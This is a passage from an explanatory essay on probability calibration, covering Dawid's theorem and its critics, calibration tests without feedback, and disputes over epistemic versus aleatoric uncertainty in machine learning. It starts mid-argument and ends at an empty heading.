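If the evaluator picks the days when the forecast chance of rain is close to 30 per cent, and there are infinitely many of them, the forecaster is certain that it will rain on close to 30 per cent of them in the long run. She is equally certain that, in the long run, 75 per cent of her 75 per cent intervals for the next day's temperature will contain the true value.

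The proof treats the forecaster's errors as a gambler's winnings in a fair game. On a picked day, the error is 1 minus the forecast if it rains and 0 minus the forecast if it stays dry.

1. The evening before, she expects an error of zero, because her forecast is her probability of rain.
2. Divide the error on the nth picked day by n and keep a running total. She expects every new term to be zero given the past, which makes the total a *martingale*, the mathematical model of a fair game.
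3. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 1/4, so the nth term adds at most 1/(4n²) to the variance of the total. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, the variance never exceeds π²/24, or about 0.41.
4. A martingale whose variance stays below a fixed limit settles down to a finite value with probability 1.
5. By a result called Kronecker's lemma, if the total of the errors divided by 1, 2, 3 and so on settles down, the plain average of the errors goes to zero. That average is pₙ − fₙ.

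The actual weather appears nowhere in these steps. All the probabilities are the forecaster's own.

The same reasoning applies to finite records. Over n picked days, she expects a squared gap of at most 1/(4n), so over 1,000 days the gap has a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points. By a standard martingale inequality, her probability of a gap of 10 percentage points or more is below one in 200 million.

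This confidence seems less strange once we see how a coherent forecaster learns from her record. The forecaster in the earlier example was 90 per cent sure that her "70 per cent" days were wet 70 per cent of the time, and allowed a 10 per cent chance that the true rate was 80 per cent. To be coherent, she should have said 71 per cent from the start, and 76 per cent after 80 wet days in 100. Tomorrow's forecast would then already take her record into account, so a further correction would count the same evidence twice. Dawid concludes that a forecaster who gets feedback and still wants to recalibrate her numbers is incoherent.

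Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, reach a similar conclusion without using a sequence of forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives 10 per cent to each of ten outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. Changing every 10 per cent to 8 would make the total 80 per cent instead of 100, so a coherent correction has to leave 10 per cent unchanged. Any three of these outcomes have a combined probability of 30 per cent, so it has to leave 30 per cent unchanged too. Dividing the possibilities into more outcomes extends the argument to every other fraction. A coherent correction can still depend on the event. If a forecaster exaggerates the chance of rain, we can change her 80 per cent for rain to 70 and her 20 per cent for a dry day to 30. But if applying the same correction to every 80 per cent improves someone's forecasts and makes them coherent, her original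 forecasts were inconsistent with the laws of probability.

### Certainty about one's own record

Real forecasters are seldom well calibrated, as far as anyone can tell from finite records, and Dawid thinks no realistic forecaster would be too confident of being an exception. Yet a coherent forecaster assigns zero probability to being miscalibrated. This violates what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which forbids assigning zero probability to anything that might happen. Dawid allows exceptions for outcomes we can safely ignore, such as a dart landing on an exactly specified point, but miscalibration isn't one of them. He describes his confidence that coherence applies universally as "shaken".

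His example is a forecaster who each day names a temperature that she thinks tomorrow's maximum has an even chance of exceeding. Over many days, 80 per cent of the maximums exceed the temperature she named. According to her own distribution, these results are independent and each had a probability of one half, like tosses of a fair coin. She therefore has to attribute the whole run to luck, however long it gets.

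Dawid recommends that a forecaster treat her own distribution as a hospital treats a diagnostic program, which it uses while the program seems to work and changes when the results are clearly wrong. He admits that such revisions are incoherent and are not guaranteed to improve her forecasts. Calibrated Bayes makes the same recommendation, and Draper (2006) argues in *Coherence and calibration* that coherence and calibration should both guide all Bayesian work.

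In a published comment on Dawid's article, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but not the conclusion. He thought it reasonable for an ideal forecaster to believe that, in the infinitely distant future, she will have learned everything about the next day's rain except what is irreducibly random. He also pointed out that no finite record can contradict a claim about a limit. This doesn't help much, because the forecaster is also nearly certain that she will be close to calibrated over her next 1,000 days.

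Kadane argues, more persuasively, that nobody has such a distribution. The forecaster would need a probability of rain for every possible history of the world up to each day, including histories in which someone publishes a new meteorological theory. A real forecaster only approximates this, and she can doubt her approximation without doubting that beliefs should be coherent. But then she also can't use the theorem to justify expecting to be calibrated.

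### Weather that defeats every forecaster

Dawid doubted that any coherent distribution would be calibrated whatever the weather, but he did not rule it out. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none would be. For any coherent forecaster, there is a possible climate in which the chance of rain depends on her forecast but never equals it. For example, the chance might be 50 points higher than her forecast when she says 50 per cent or less, and 50 points lower otherwise. It would then rain on 80 per cent of the days when she forecasts a 30 per cent chance. This doesn't contradict Dawid's theorem, because her distribution gives such records a probability of zero. Foster and Vohra's forecaster avoids the problem by choosing her forecasts partly at random, but forecasts chosen that way are not degrees of belief.

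Such a climate is contrived, so the next question was how common these failures are among all possible weather records. Mark Schervish proved that every forecaster fails on uncountably many records. He also proved that there are uncountably many records on which all computable forecasters fail, meaning those whose methods a computer could carry out. He concluded that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability". Dawid replied that the records on which all computable forecasters fail must still be sparse in some sense, because every computable Bayesian gives them a total probability of zero.

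Belot (2013) tries to undercut that reply with a different measure of size in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, which is also the source for this account of the exchange. He uses a weak standard that requires the average error to go to zero on two sets of days, those with forecasts of at least 50 per cent and those with lower ones. Two players take turns adding a stretch of days to an infinite weather record. The first wants a given forecaster to be calibrated on that record, and the second wants to prevent it. On her turn, the second player makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 per cent and keeps it dry otherwise, so the forecast is wrong by at least 50 points on every day she adds. If she continues for long enough, the average error in one of the two sets reaches at least 25 points, whatever the first player wrote earlier. She can repeat this on every turn, so the first player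 always loses.

When the second player can always win, topologists call the first player's target set "meagre" and regard its members as rare. In this sense, a typical continuous curve has no slope at any point. Belot concludes that Bayesians must be certain of succeeding at a task at which every one of them fails on a typical record.

Belot's conclusion is alarming only if we should expect topologically typical records. The second player could instead add dry days on one turn until the frequency of rain falls below 10 per cent, then wet days on the next until it rises above 90 per cent. So on a typical record, the frequency of rain swings back and forth forever. Anyone who expected typical records would also have to expect that the frequency of heads in repeated coin tosses never settles. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues similarly argue that Belot's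 topological conditions require extreme prior beliefs about matters such as the limits of frequencies. Their own standard of modesty is that rival scientific opinions should respond to new facts in a way that can settle the dispute.

This objection weakens Belot's argument considerably but leaves Oakes's result intact. A forecaster's certainty that she will be calibrated follows from her prior, so other people have no reason to share it unless they find the prior plausible. More reassuringly, Dawid's paper also shows that if the forecaster's model includes the process that really produces the weather, and her prior doesn't rule out any part of the model, then under weak conditions she will almost certainly be calibrated in fact. The forecaster who allowed only a 10 or 20 per cent chance of rain, in a town where it rains on half the days, was just as sure of her calibration, but her model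 didn't include the real process.

A forecaster with a wrong model can still pass the simplest calibration check. In the town where two dry days and two wet days alternate, a forecaster who treats the days as independent will soon give about a 50 per cent chance of rain every day, which matches the overall frequency. Her error shows up only in a selection of days, such as those after two dry ones, when it always rains. The theorem covers that selection too, so she had been certain that her forecasts would match the frequency of rain on those days.

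### Answering without learning the results

In many tests of calibration, people answer all the questions before they learn whether any answer was right. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, reviewed when a coherent agent should expect to be calibrated. With outcome feedback, it always does. Without feedback, it expects to be calibrated on an exchangeable set of events if and only if it regards the events as independent. Events are exchangeable for an agent if their order doesn't affect its probabilities, as with repeated tosses of one coin.

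Coin C, whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, shows why independence matters. If the forecaster has to give probabilities for 1,000 tosses of a single C coin before she sees any of them, she should say 50 per cent for each toss. But every number of heads from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, so she expects the frequency of heads to differ from her forecast by 25 percentage points on average. She sees only a 10 per cent chance that it will be within 5 points.

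In 1,000 tosses of the fair coin A, the frequency of heads has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, and it will be within 5 points of 50 per cent about 99.9 per cent of the time. The forecaster's best estimate of the frequency is 50 per cent for both A and C, but for C this estimate is an average of possible frequencies that are mostly far from 50 per cent.

The difference comes from the errors that the tosses share. Suppose an agent gives probability p to each of n exchangeable events. According to its own beliefs, the frequency with which they happen has a variance of

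p(1 − p)/n + (1 − 1/n)c,

where c is the probability that two of the events both happen, minus p². The first term shrinks as the number of events grows, but the second approaches c. For independent events c is zero. For coin C the probability of two heads is 1/3, so c is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and the standard deviation of the frequency approaches 0.29. More tosses won't reduce it, but a new C coin for each toss would, because different coins don't share a bias.

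Outcome feedback also closes the gap. If the forecaster sees each toss before she forecasts the next one, her forecast is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). If the coin's true chance of heads is 80 per cent, then without feedback she says 50 per cent throughout and is about 30 points too low. With feedback, she says 75 per cent after 8 heads in 10 tosses and 79.4 per cent after 80 in 100. After 1,000 tosses, the gap between her average forecast and the frequency of heads is about one percentage point, averaged over every bias the coin might have.

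J. M. Harrison argued in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* (1977) that someone who is unsure of her own calibration will never regard any two events as independent. The same person assesses all of them, so a mistake about one is some evidence that her judgement is poor on the others. This applies even to general-knowledge questions that a forecaster would naturally treat as independent, such as Dawid's examples of the height of the Eiffel Tower, the freezing point of mercury and the population of the USSR. Suppose she says "80 per cent" for 1,000 answers because she thinks it equally likely that she is right 90 or 70 per cent of the time when she feels this sure. Her 80 per cent is the correct probability for each answer, but she expects the share she gets right to differ from 80 per cent by about 10 points.

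These results are about idealised agents, but they have implications for trained models. Evaluators usually give a language model a whole test without telling it which answers were right, and its parameters don't change between questions. Its answers may also share errors, for instance if many depend on the same outdated source. Even an ideal Bayesian in that position should expect some calibration error on a single test beyond what chance would produce. The parallel is imperfect because developers often give models a form of feedback by training them on questions with known answers. That training can remove errors common to the training questions and the test, but not those that appear only in the test.

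### Rational people on a hard quiz

Psychologists have tested many people without giving them feedback, and often found that people's confidence exceeds the share of their answers that are right. The usual conclusion is that people are irrationally overconfident. Kadane and Lichtenstein noted that earlier research hadn't tested whether people regarded the questions as independent, but guessed that this didn't invalidate its findings of widespread overconfidence.

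In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst (2023) asks when the conclusion follows. He calls people overconfident only if they are more confident than their evidence justifies, and "over-calibrated" if fewer of their answers are right than their confidence implies. Most work on calibration would call both groups overconfident.

Suppose Calvin takes a geography quiz with questions drawn at random from a textbook. He knows everything we know about the quiz, and he has seen the questions. If we learned that his evidence justified an average confidence of 80 per cent in certain answers, we should be 80 per cent confident in each of them. Dorst calls this condition deference. The second condition, independence, is that once we know this average, learning whether some of the answers were right shouldn't change our confidence in the others. If both conditions hold, we should expect about 80 per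 cent of these answers to be right, so a different result is evidence about Calvin's rationality.

Dorst gives an example in which Calvin is 80 per cent confident in each of 50 answers. We initially think the average confidence his evidence justifies is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 60 to 99. The probability that it is below 75 per cent, which would make Calvin substantially overconfident, is therefore 37.5 per cent. Learning that 70 per cent of his answers were right raises this probability to 78 per cent.

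Deference fails when we know something that Calvin doesn't. Suppose we discover that the quiz was tricky, so that answers deserving any given level of confidence were right 10 percentage points less often than usual. Getting 70 per cent right is then about what we should expect from a rational person who says 80 per cent, so the same result now lowers the probability of substantial overconfidence from 37.5 to 22 per cent.

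The tosses are not independent in Dorst's example of an urn with 60 two-headed and 40 two-tailed coins. Someone will draw a single coin and toss it ten times. The right probability of heads is 60 per cent for each toss, but either all ten tosses or none will land heads. A forecaster who gives the right probability therefore knows in advance that the forecasts will be miscalibrated.

Test-setters can cause similar problems by how they choose questions. Dorst opens by asking which American city in each of three pairs has more people: Denver or Phoenix, San Jose or Seattle, Indianapolis or Columbus. The answers are Phoenix, San Jose and Columbus. On questions like these, people were right only 45 per cent of the time, but their confidence averaged 75 per cent. A rational person who is told that the setter picked such pairs because the obvious answer is wrong will lower her confidence. If she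 isn't told, she has the same evidence as she would for pairs picked at random, and she will be wrong more often than her confidence implies without having reasoned badly.

Choosing questions after seeing the answers is worse. Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions with 80 per cent confidence and gets 80 right. A setter who keeps only the 20 wrong answers and 20 of the right ones can report that she was right half the time. Dawid's theorem rules out this selection because the evaluator must choose each question before knowing its outcome.

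A milder form of this selection may explain part of the *hard-easy effect*, in which people are too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. Dorst simulated a rational answerer who always knows how likely her answer is to be right. She was calibrated over all the simulated tests, but her average confidence was 72.7 per cent on tests where she got 60 per cent right, and 77 per cent on tests where she got 90 per cent right. A low score comes partly from difficult questions, which she can recognise and be less confident about, and partly from bad luck, which she can't foresee.

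To test the method on people, Dorst recruited 200 US residents online and showed each 20 random pairs from the 20 largest American cities. Participants picked the city they thought was larger and gave their confidence from 50 to 100 per cent. He excluded one person who failed an attention check, and counted a question as hard if fewer than 75 per cent of the answers to it were right.

| Questions | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
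|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.8% | 68.0% | 11.8 points too high |
| Hard | 75.1% | 45.2% | 29.9 points too high |
| Easy | 84.7% | 92.1% | 7.4 points too low |

He compared these results with simulations of rational people who had the same success rates. The simulated people were also miscalibrated, but their accuracy rose more steeply with their confidence than the real participants' did. If the simulation is a good model of the test, the participants fell short of perfect rationality, though by less than a comparison with perfect calibration would suggest. A second simulation, in which people's confidence varied randomly around the rational level, matched the data much more closely. But the real participants got 45.2 per cent of the hard questions right, and this simulation, which treated the questions as independent, produced a share of 51.5 per cent or lower in only 183 of 8 million runs.

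Dorst therefore thinks that errors are correlated across questions, as we might expect when the questions share a subject. A third simulation, in which the evidence was more misleading on some tests than on others, fit the data well even when it assumed that people were perfectly rational. He added this explanation after seeing the data, and he presents the experiment only as a demonstration of the method.

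His results don't exclude irrational causes. Kadane and Fischhoff think it plausible that people expect a certain level of difficulty, such as 70 per cent right, and adjust too little when a test is harder or easier than that. Both explanations could be partly right. We can't tell from the hard-easy effect alone how much of the gap is irrational, because some of the effect would appear even if people were rational.

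### Predicted error instead of zero error

Dorst proposes working out how miscalibrated rational people would be on the same test and comparing the real error with that instead of with zero. An evaluator can do something similar for a single agent, using the idea behind Rubin's posterior predictive check. The evaluator uses the agent's probabilities for whole sets of outcomes to simulate many possible results of the test, calculates the calibration error in each, and checks how often it is at least as large as the real one.

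Suppose a forecaster who gets no feedback says 50 per cent for heads on each of 1,000 tosses, and 600 land heads, a gap of 10 percentage points. If she believed the coin was A, she assigned a probability of less than one in a billion to a gap at least this large, so her beliefs were almost certainly wrong. If she believed it was C, she assigned that a probability of 80 per cent, so the result is no reason to doubt her. Her forecasts for single tosses are the same in both cases, so the evaluator needs her joint probabilities to tell them apart.

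A bad forecaster might use this method to excuse his errors by claiming that they were correlated. The man in the Atacama desert gives a 99 per cent chance of rain every day. If he treats the days as independent, he gives 30 dry days in a row a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, and he fails the check when they occur. But he could instead say he is 99 per cent sure that it will rain every day and 1 per cent sure that it will never rain. Thirty dry days then have a probability of 1 per cent, and he can claim he was unlucky.

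An evaluator can check this excuse because it also requires him to drop his forecast from 99 per cent to zero after a single dry day. Similarly, a forecaster who claims to have been thinking of coin C has to say 67 per cent after seeing one head. The evaluator can reveal some of the results and ask for new forecasts. If the forecasts don't change as the excuse requires, the agent didn't have the beliefs it claimed. Once the agent receives every result before its next forecast, Dawid's theorem rules out almost all such excuses. Whatever a coherent agent believes, the gap it predicts over 1,000 forecasts has a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points.

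The evaluator can also score the forecasts for all the tosses together. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who assumes coin A receives a penalty of 693 for any sequence of 1,000 tosses. One who assumes coin C receives 676 if 600 tosses land heads, but 696 if 500 do. Allowing for shared errors slightly increases the penalty when there are none, so an agent can't improve its score by claiming them everywhere.

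A series of tests provides another check. An agent that blames shared errors must still expect its errors to average out to zero. If it also thinks that its confidence on each test is as likely to be too low as too high, and that errors on different tests are unrelated, the probability that its confidence will be too high on all of ten tests is about 0.1 per cent. A developer whose model's confidence exceeds its success rate on test after test can't then plausibly blame bad luck. The argument is weaker if the agent expects to be slightly too confident on most tests and far too cautious on a few, or if a single error affects all the tests, as when they all depend on the same outdated source.

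The evaluator should get the agent's joint probabilities before the test, because a shared error that fits the results is easy to invent afterwards. Dawid likewise wants the forecaster to decide in advance which failures would count against her distribution. Even a shared-error explanation that passes every check shows only that the agent's beliefs were consistent with its results. A user who trusted the agent's 50 per cent when betting on a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time has still lost money. Dorst regards calibration scores as a good guide to how wrong past judgements were, and so to how people can improve, but a poor guide to how rational those judgements were.

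## Whether "what more data would resolve" is one quantity

A forecaster who sees each toss of coin C before forecasting the next ends up close to calibrated, because she learns the coin's bias from the tosses. She would learn nothing from tosses of coin A. The case for reporting a second number beside the forecast assumes that, for real questions too, more data would remove a definite part of the uncertainty and leave the rest. Several recent papers argue that this part is undefined until someone specifies the data, the method of learning from it, and the decision.

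### The definition from 2017

Much of machine learning took the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty from Kendall and Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017). They define epistemic uncertainty as doubt about the model that can be "explained away given enough data". Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the observations, such as camera sensor noise, and remains however many photographs the developer collects.

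In one test, they trained a network to label every pixel in photographs of roads. They estimated the reducible part by running the network 50 times on each photograph, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measuring how much its outputs varied. They estimated the irreducible part by training the network to predict the noise. The two estimates have different units, so only values in the same column can be compared.

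| Training data | Test photographs | Reducible part | Irreducible part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the road set | Roads | 1.96 | 0.106 |
| Half of the road set | Roads | 1.66 | 0.156 |
| All of the road set | Roads | 1.36 | 0.111 |
| A quarter of the road set | Rooms | 10.9 | 0.247 |
| All of the road set | Rooms | 11.8 | 0.264 |

The results for photographs of roads fit the definition. Four times as much training data lowered the reducible part by about 30 per cent, and the irreducible part showed no trend. But extra photographs of roads did not lower the reducible part for photographs of rooms. Kendall and Gal acknowledge that training data doesn't remove uncertainty about cases unlike the training set. They also write that the irreducible part doesn't increase for such cases, but it more than doubled for the photographs of rooms. In another task, estimating distances, more training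 data lowered the reducible part even for an unfamiliar set of photographs, from 15.0 to 4.87.

Kendall and Gal say on their conference poster that a more precise sensor can explain away the irreducible part too. So a developer can remove both kinds of doubt, one by taking more photographs and the other by buying a better camera.

### Conflicting definitions

*Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) lists seven schools of thought about the two terms and shows that they conflict even in very simple cases. In one example, a learner has narrowed the probability of an event down to either 0 or 1, as with coin B. Researchers who measure reducible uncertainty by how much the remaining possibilities disagree say it is at its maximum. Those who count the remaining possibilities say it is close to zero, because only two are left. The entropy split gives coin B a reducible part of 0.693 and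 coin C only 0.193, while counting possibilities would put coin C far ahead. A third group measures how far a case is from the training data and can't answer without knowing how many similar coins the learner has seen.

The irreducible part has the same problem. In the town where two dry days and two wet days alternate, a forecaster who treats the days as independent will always give a 50 per cent chance of rain. Some researchers call uncertainty irreducible if the best model of the chosen type would still have it after unlimited data, which makes all of hers irreducible. Others count only the uncertainty that would remain for every possible model given the available information. Here there is none, because a model that uses the last two days' weather predicts the next day perfectly. Kirchhof and colleagues make the same point about a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve.

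They also cite experiments by Bálint Mucsányi and others, who estimated both parts with many methods and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two estimates. Estimates of the irreducible part were also about as good at detecting unfamiliar images as estimates of the reducible part, which the task supposedly needs. The problem could be with the estimates rather than the distinction, but a developer who reports both numbers may be adding little information by including the second.

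### Starting from a decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, propose to start from a decision instead. An agent has to choose an act *a* without knowing the outcome *z*, and each combination of act and outcome has a loss. The agent chooses the act with the lowest expected loss under its own beliefs *p*. Its uncertainty is that lowest expected loss:

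h(p) = min over a of E[loss(a, z)].

If the act is to state a number and the loss is the squared distance from the outcome, h is the variance. If the act is to state probabilities and the loss is the logarithmic penalty, h is the entropy. Entropy is therefore the right measure for the second kind of decision, and other kinds need other measures.

To find the reducible part of its uncertainty, the agent considers what new data might show, works out how uncertain it would be after each possible result, and averages the reductions. For example, a model might estimate a 30 per cent chance that a patient has a fracture, and a second scan would change this to 10 or 50 per cent with equal probability.

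| Loss | Uncertainty now | Average after the scan | Expected fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for any wrong decision about a cast | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 4 for a missed fracture, 1 for a needless cast | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Brier penalty | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 0.611 | 0.509 | 0.102 |

A doctor who minds both mistakes equally gains nothing from the scan. She would leave off the cast at a 30 per cent or 10 per cent chance of a fracture, and at 50 per cent the two choices have the same expected loss. A doctor who minds a missed fracture four times as much as an unnecessary cast would put on a cast now, at an expected loss of 0.7. After the scan, she would either leave it off at 10 per cent, for an expected loss of 0.4, or put it on at 50 per cent, for an expected loss of 0.5.

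Users with different stakes can all use the same calibrated probability, but this table shows that no single figure for reducible uncertainty works for all of them. A model could instead report the possible later forecasts, 10 and 50 per cent, so that each doctor could do her own calculation.

The account also requires the agent to say how it will collect data and learn from them. Once these and the loss are fixed, the expected fall has a definite value for any learning method, even one with no probability distribution over its own parameters. The irreducible part is, in principle, what would remain after unlimited data. Bickford Smith and colleagues advise against giving it much attention, because nobody has unlimited data. They think it is more useful to estimate the effect of a particular finite batch.

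### Uncertainty and accuracy

In this account, uncertainty depends only on the agent's own beliefs, so it can be small when the agent's forecasts are terrible. Suppose a newcomer to a town gives a 5 per cent chance of rain every day, although it really rains on half of the days, at random. She expects a Brier penalty of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Her actual average penalty is

0.5 × 0.95² + 0.5 × 0.05² = 0.4525.

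The calibration term accounts for 0.2025 of this, and the variation in the weather itself for the other 0.25.

Once she has seen enough days, she says 50 per cent. Her uncertainty has risen from 0.0475 to 0.25, while her actual penalty has fallen from 0.4525 to 0.25. Anyone who treated falling uncertainty as a sign of progress would have concluded that her forecasts were getting worse, when they were improving. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore say that a model's uncertainty alone doesn't reliably show whether we can trust it, and that developers need to compare its forecasts with outside evidence.

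### Information gain is an estimate

The reducible part of the entropy split is also called the information gain. Programs that choose which examples people should label often use it as a score, called BALD. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that it is only an estimate, and sometimes a poor one, of how far the model's uncertainty will fall in the long run, though many researchers treat it as a measurement.

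Coin C shows why. Before the first toss, the information gain is 0.193 nats. If the coin is in fact fair, the forecaster will end up at 50 per cent, where she began, and the entropy of her forecast won't fall. If it lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the entropy will fall by 0.368, and if it has two heads, by 0.693. The information gain is the average fall over all the biases she considers possible, weighted by her prior, and it differs from the actual fall for nearly every coin. After 100 tosses, the information gain is only about 0.005, and it is much closer to the actual fall because she has little left to learn.

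Bickford Smith and colleagues found large errors of this kind even in simple simulations where the model was certain to reach the truth eventually. A model that has seen little data can't simulate its future data accurately, so it misjudges how much it will learn from that data. They add that in some earlier experiments with small data sets, assuming that all of the model's uncertainty was reducible would have been more accurate than using the information gain.

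Yet in experiments on choosing examples to label, BALD led to better models than total entropy did, even though total entropy better estimated the long-run fall. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that BALD succeeds because it also estimates how much the next observation will reduce the model's uncertainty about its parameters. This estimate is exactly right for the first toss of coin C, since the forecaster's uncertainty about the bias falls by 0.193 whichever side comes up. A program that picks a few examples at a time benefits from a good estimate of the next step, even if its long-run estimate is poor. Bickford Smith and colleagues don't claim that this holds in every setting.

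### Data from the wrong place

The source of the data can matter more than the amount. In a single-author preprint, *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves this with a small example, which we can retell as a story about weather.

A forecaster lives in a valley, which Young calls region 0, where it rains on half of the days, at random. Beyond the mountains, in region 1, it rains either every day or never, and she thinks the two are equally likely. All her records come from the valley. She must predict whether it will rain in region 1 tomorrow.

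She says 50 per cent. Valley weather is the same whether the far side is wet or dry, so a million more days of valley records would leave her at 50. A report of one day's weather from the far side would move her to 0 or 100.

Young uses this example to prove that the usual measure of reducible uncertainty conflicts with the usual definition:

1. The measure is the entropy split. The total is 0.693, and someone who knows the far side's climate has no doubt left, so all 0.693 is reducible.
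2. According to the definition, the reducible part is whatever more training data would remove. The training data come from the valley and remove nothing, so none of the 0.693 is reducible.
3. The same doubt can't be both wholly reducible and wholly irreducible, so no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition.

Under the measure, doubt counts as reducible even when no amount of training data affects it. If we keep the definition instead, we have to call doubt irreducible even when a single observation would resolve it.

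Young proposes three categories instead of two. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if the forecaster knew the hidden fact. More data from the same source removes sample-reducible uncertainty, but only data from a different source removes mechanism-reducible uncertainty.

| Question | Aleatoric | Sample-reducible | Mechanism-reducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in a valley where any daily chance is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.193 | 0 |
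| Rain on the far side, which is always wet or always dry | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Rain on the far side, where the daily chance is 90 or 10 per cent | 0.325 | 0 | 0.368 |

For the last question, one day's report from the far side lowers the mechanism-reducible part from 0.368 to 0.146, and Young's formula guarantees that less than 0.01 remains after ten days.

The valley records are completely useless only if none of them come from the far side. Suppose one record in a thousand does, and the far side is always wet or always dry. A thousand records will then contain no far-side day about 37 per cent of the time, so on average about 37 per cent of the doubt remains. After 10,000 records, almost none remains. For most real data sets, then, the practical question is probably how slowly more data from the usual source would resolve the doubt, not whether it ever could.

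New data can also move doubt from one category to another. Suppose a referee tosses two fair coins and asks for a forecast of the second. Learning how the first one landed wouldn't help, so the doubt is all aleatoric with respect to that fact. If the referee then announces that the two coins match, the forecast is still 50 per cent, but learning the first result would now settle the question. In Young's version of this example, the announcement raises the information gain from zero to 0.693.

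Disagreement between networks, the usual practical estimate of reducible uncertainty, was far too low on Young's example. Young trained groups of eight small networks on the version with a 90 or 10 per cent chance, where the correct figure is 0.368. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, although the reducible uncertainty had not changed. It fell because all the networks had learned to predict 50 per cent.

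Young adds that a forecaster in this position passes every calibration check. This is true if the check covers many separate pairs of valleys and far sides, because half of the far sides are wet. If an evaluator checks a single far side for ten days, the 50 per cent forecasts will be visibly wrong, but the first day's observation would already have shown whether that side is wet.

A reader can check the proof of the conflict by hand, so it matters little that the paper is a preprint. Young's claims about how badly current estimates perform are less secure, because the experiments use small artificial problems.

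### Asking the user

A language model can also get data from the person it is talking to. In an example from Kirchhof and colleagues, much like the question about when "the war" ended, a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without saying in which country. More training data wouldn't tell the model which country this user means, but a clarifying question probably would. They cite an estimate that ambiguities like this appear in 56 per cent of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of queries to Google.

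At this point in the conversation, the text doesn't determine an answer, so even a perfect model couldn't be sure without asking. The engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen considered similar cases in 2009. On their view, calling an uncertainty reducible or irreducible only tells others whether the modeller intends to reduce it. Kirchhof and colleagues apply this view to conversations, where the uncertainty counts as reducible until the agent decides to stop asking, and as irreducible from then on.

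That seems too subjective, because whether a question would help is a matter of fact. In Young's terms, the uncertainty is mechanism-reducible, with the user as the mechanism. Suppose the user is equally likely to want either of two release dates. As in the example of the doctor and the specialist, a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 unit and a question carries a loss of 0.1. Unlike the specialist, the user may not know the answer. If there is only an even chance that he does, the expected loss from asking is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35, which is still lower than the 0.5 from guessing.

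The model could also give both dates and say which country each belongs to. If the longer answer gives the user a loss of 0.05, it is better than asking. The uncertainty in Bickford Smith and colleagues' sense then falls from 0.5 to 0.05, although the model has learned nothing. This is the figure needed to decide what to do, though it will seem strange to anyone who thinks of uncertainty as a state of knowledge.

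### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the distinction can say that they never meant it to be absolute. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, say that what counts as "reducible" depends on the features that describe each case, the possible outcomes, the class of models, and the process that produces the data. In their example, two groups overlap on one measurement but separate completely when a second is added. The second measurement removes the aleatoric uncertainty but makes the model harder to fit, so the epistemic uncertainty goes up until more data arrive. Similarly, Heiss and colleagues call uncertainty aleatoric if further examples drawn in the same way wouldn't reduce it, and accept that measuring additional features might.

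This reply answers the charge of incoherence, because once we fix the setting, the split is definite for each of the three coins. The arguments about when to ask a specialist or which coin to try also still hold, because each was about a specified source of information.

Young responds that anyone who says "reducible by some data" already accepts that reducibility depends on the source, and that common practice ignores this. Some programs respond to uncertain cases by collecting more data of the usual kind. Researchers often validate an estimate of epistemic uncertainty by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows, and at least one widely used method has this shrinkage built into its formula. These are fair criticisms of the practice, but they don't apply to a developer who says which source she means.

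The idea that some uncertainty is irreducible in itself is harder to defend. Even the toss of a fair coin might be predictable from a good enough film of the coin leaving the thumb. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2025) argues that when social scientists call a life outcome unpredictable, they can only mean unpredictable from the information collected so far. Researchers can show that uncertainty was reducible by reducing it, but if they fail, they can't tell whether they have reached a limit or missed a useful measurement.

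Physics may be an exception. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) separates uncertainty that is irreducible only relative to a chosen model from uncertainty that is fundamental in the underlying theory. According to standard quantum theory, for example, no measurement could reveal when a particular radioactive atom will decay. Forecasters of weather, illness or exam answers rarely have such a theory.

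So the two-quantity view holds, but in a modified form. A forecaster can usefully report how much a particular source of information is likely to help with a given decision, but she may need a separate figure for each source. If the model can't read a clear scan, the specialist may be well worth paying, while a thousand more training scans from the same hospital might not help at all. If the model reported only a high epistemic uncertainty, the doctor wouldn't know which of these to pay for.

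Each of these figures also depends on the forecaster's beliefs about what the source will show. The forecaster in the valley expects one report from the far side to remove all her doubt, because she is certain that the far side is always wet or always dry. If it rains there on half of the days, a single report of a wet day will raise her forecast to 100 per cent. She will then expect a Brier penalty of zero, but her average penalty will double from 0.25 to 0.5.

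## Whether uncertainty about one's own ignorance can be checked

The forecaster in the valley was sure that a single report would settle the matter, and she could not have learned from her own forecasts that she was wrong. An evaluator can test forecasts of a 70 per cent chance of rain by counting wet days. A claim that the chance is "about 70 per cent, but it could be anything from 50 to 90" is harder to test, because it is a second-order distribution and nobody ever observes the true probability it describes.

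### Scoring a claim about ignorance

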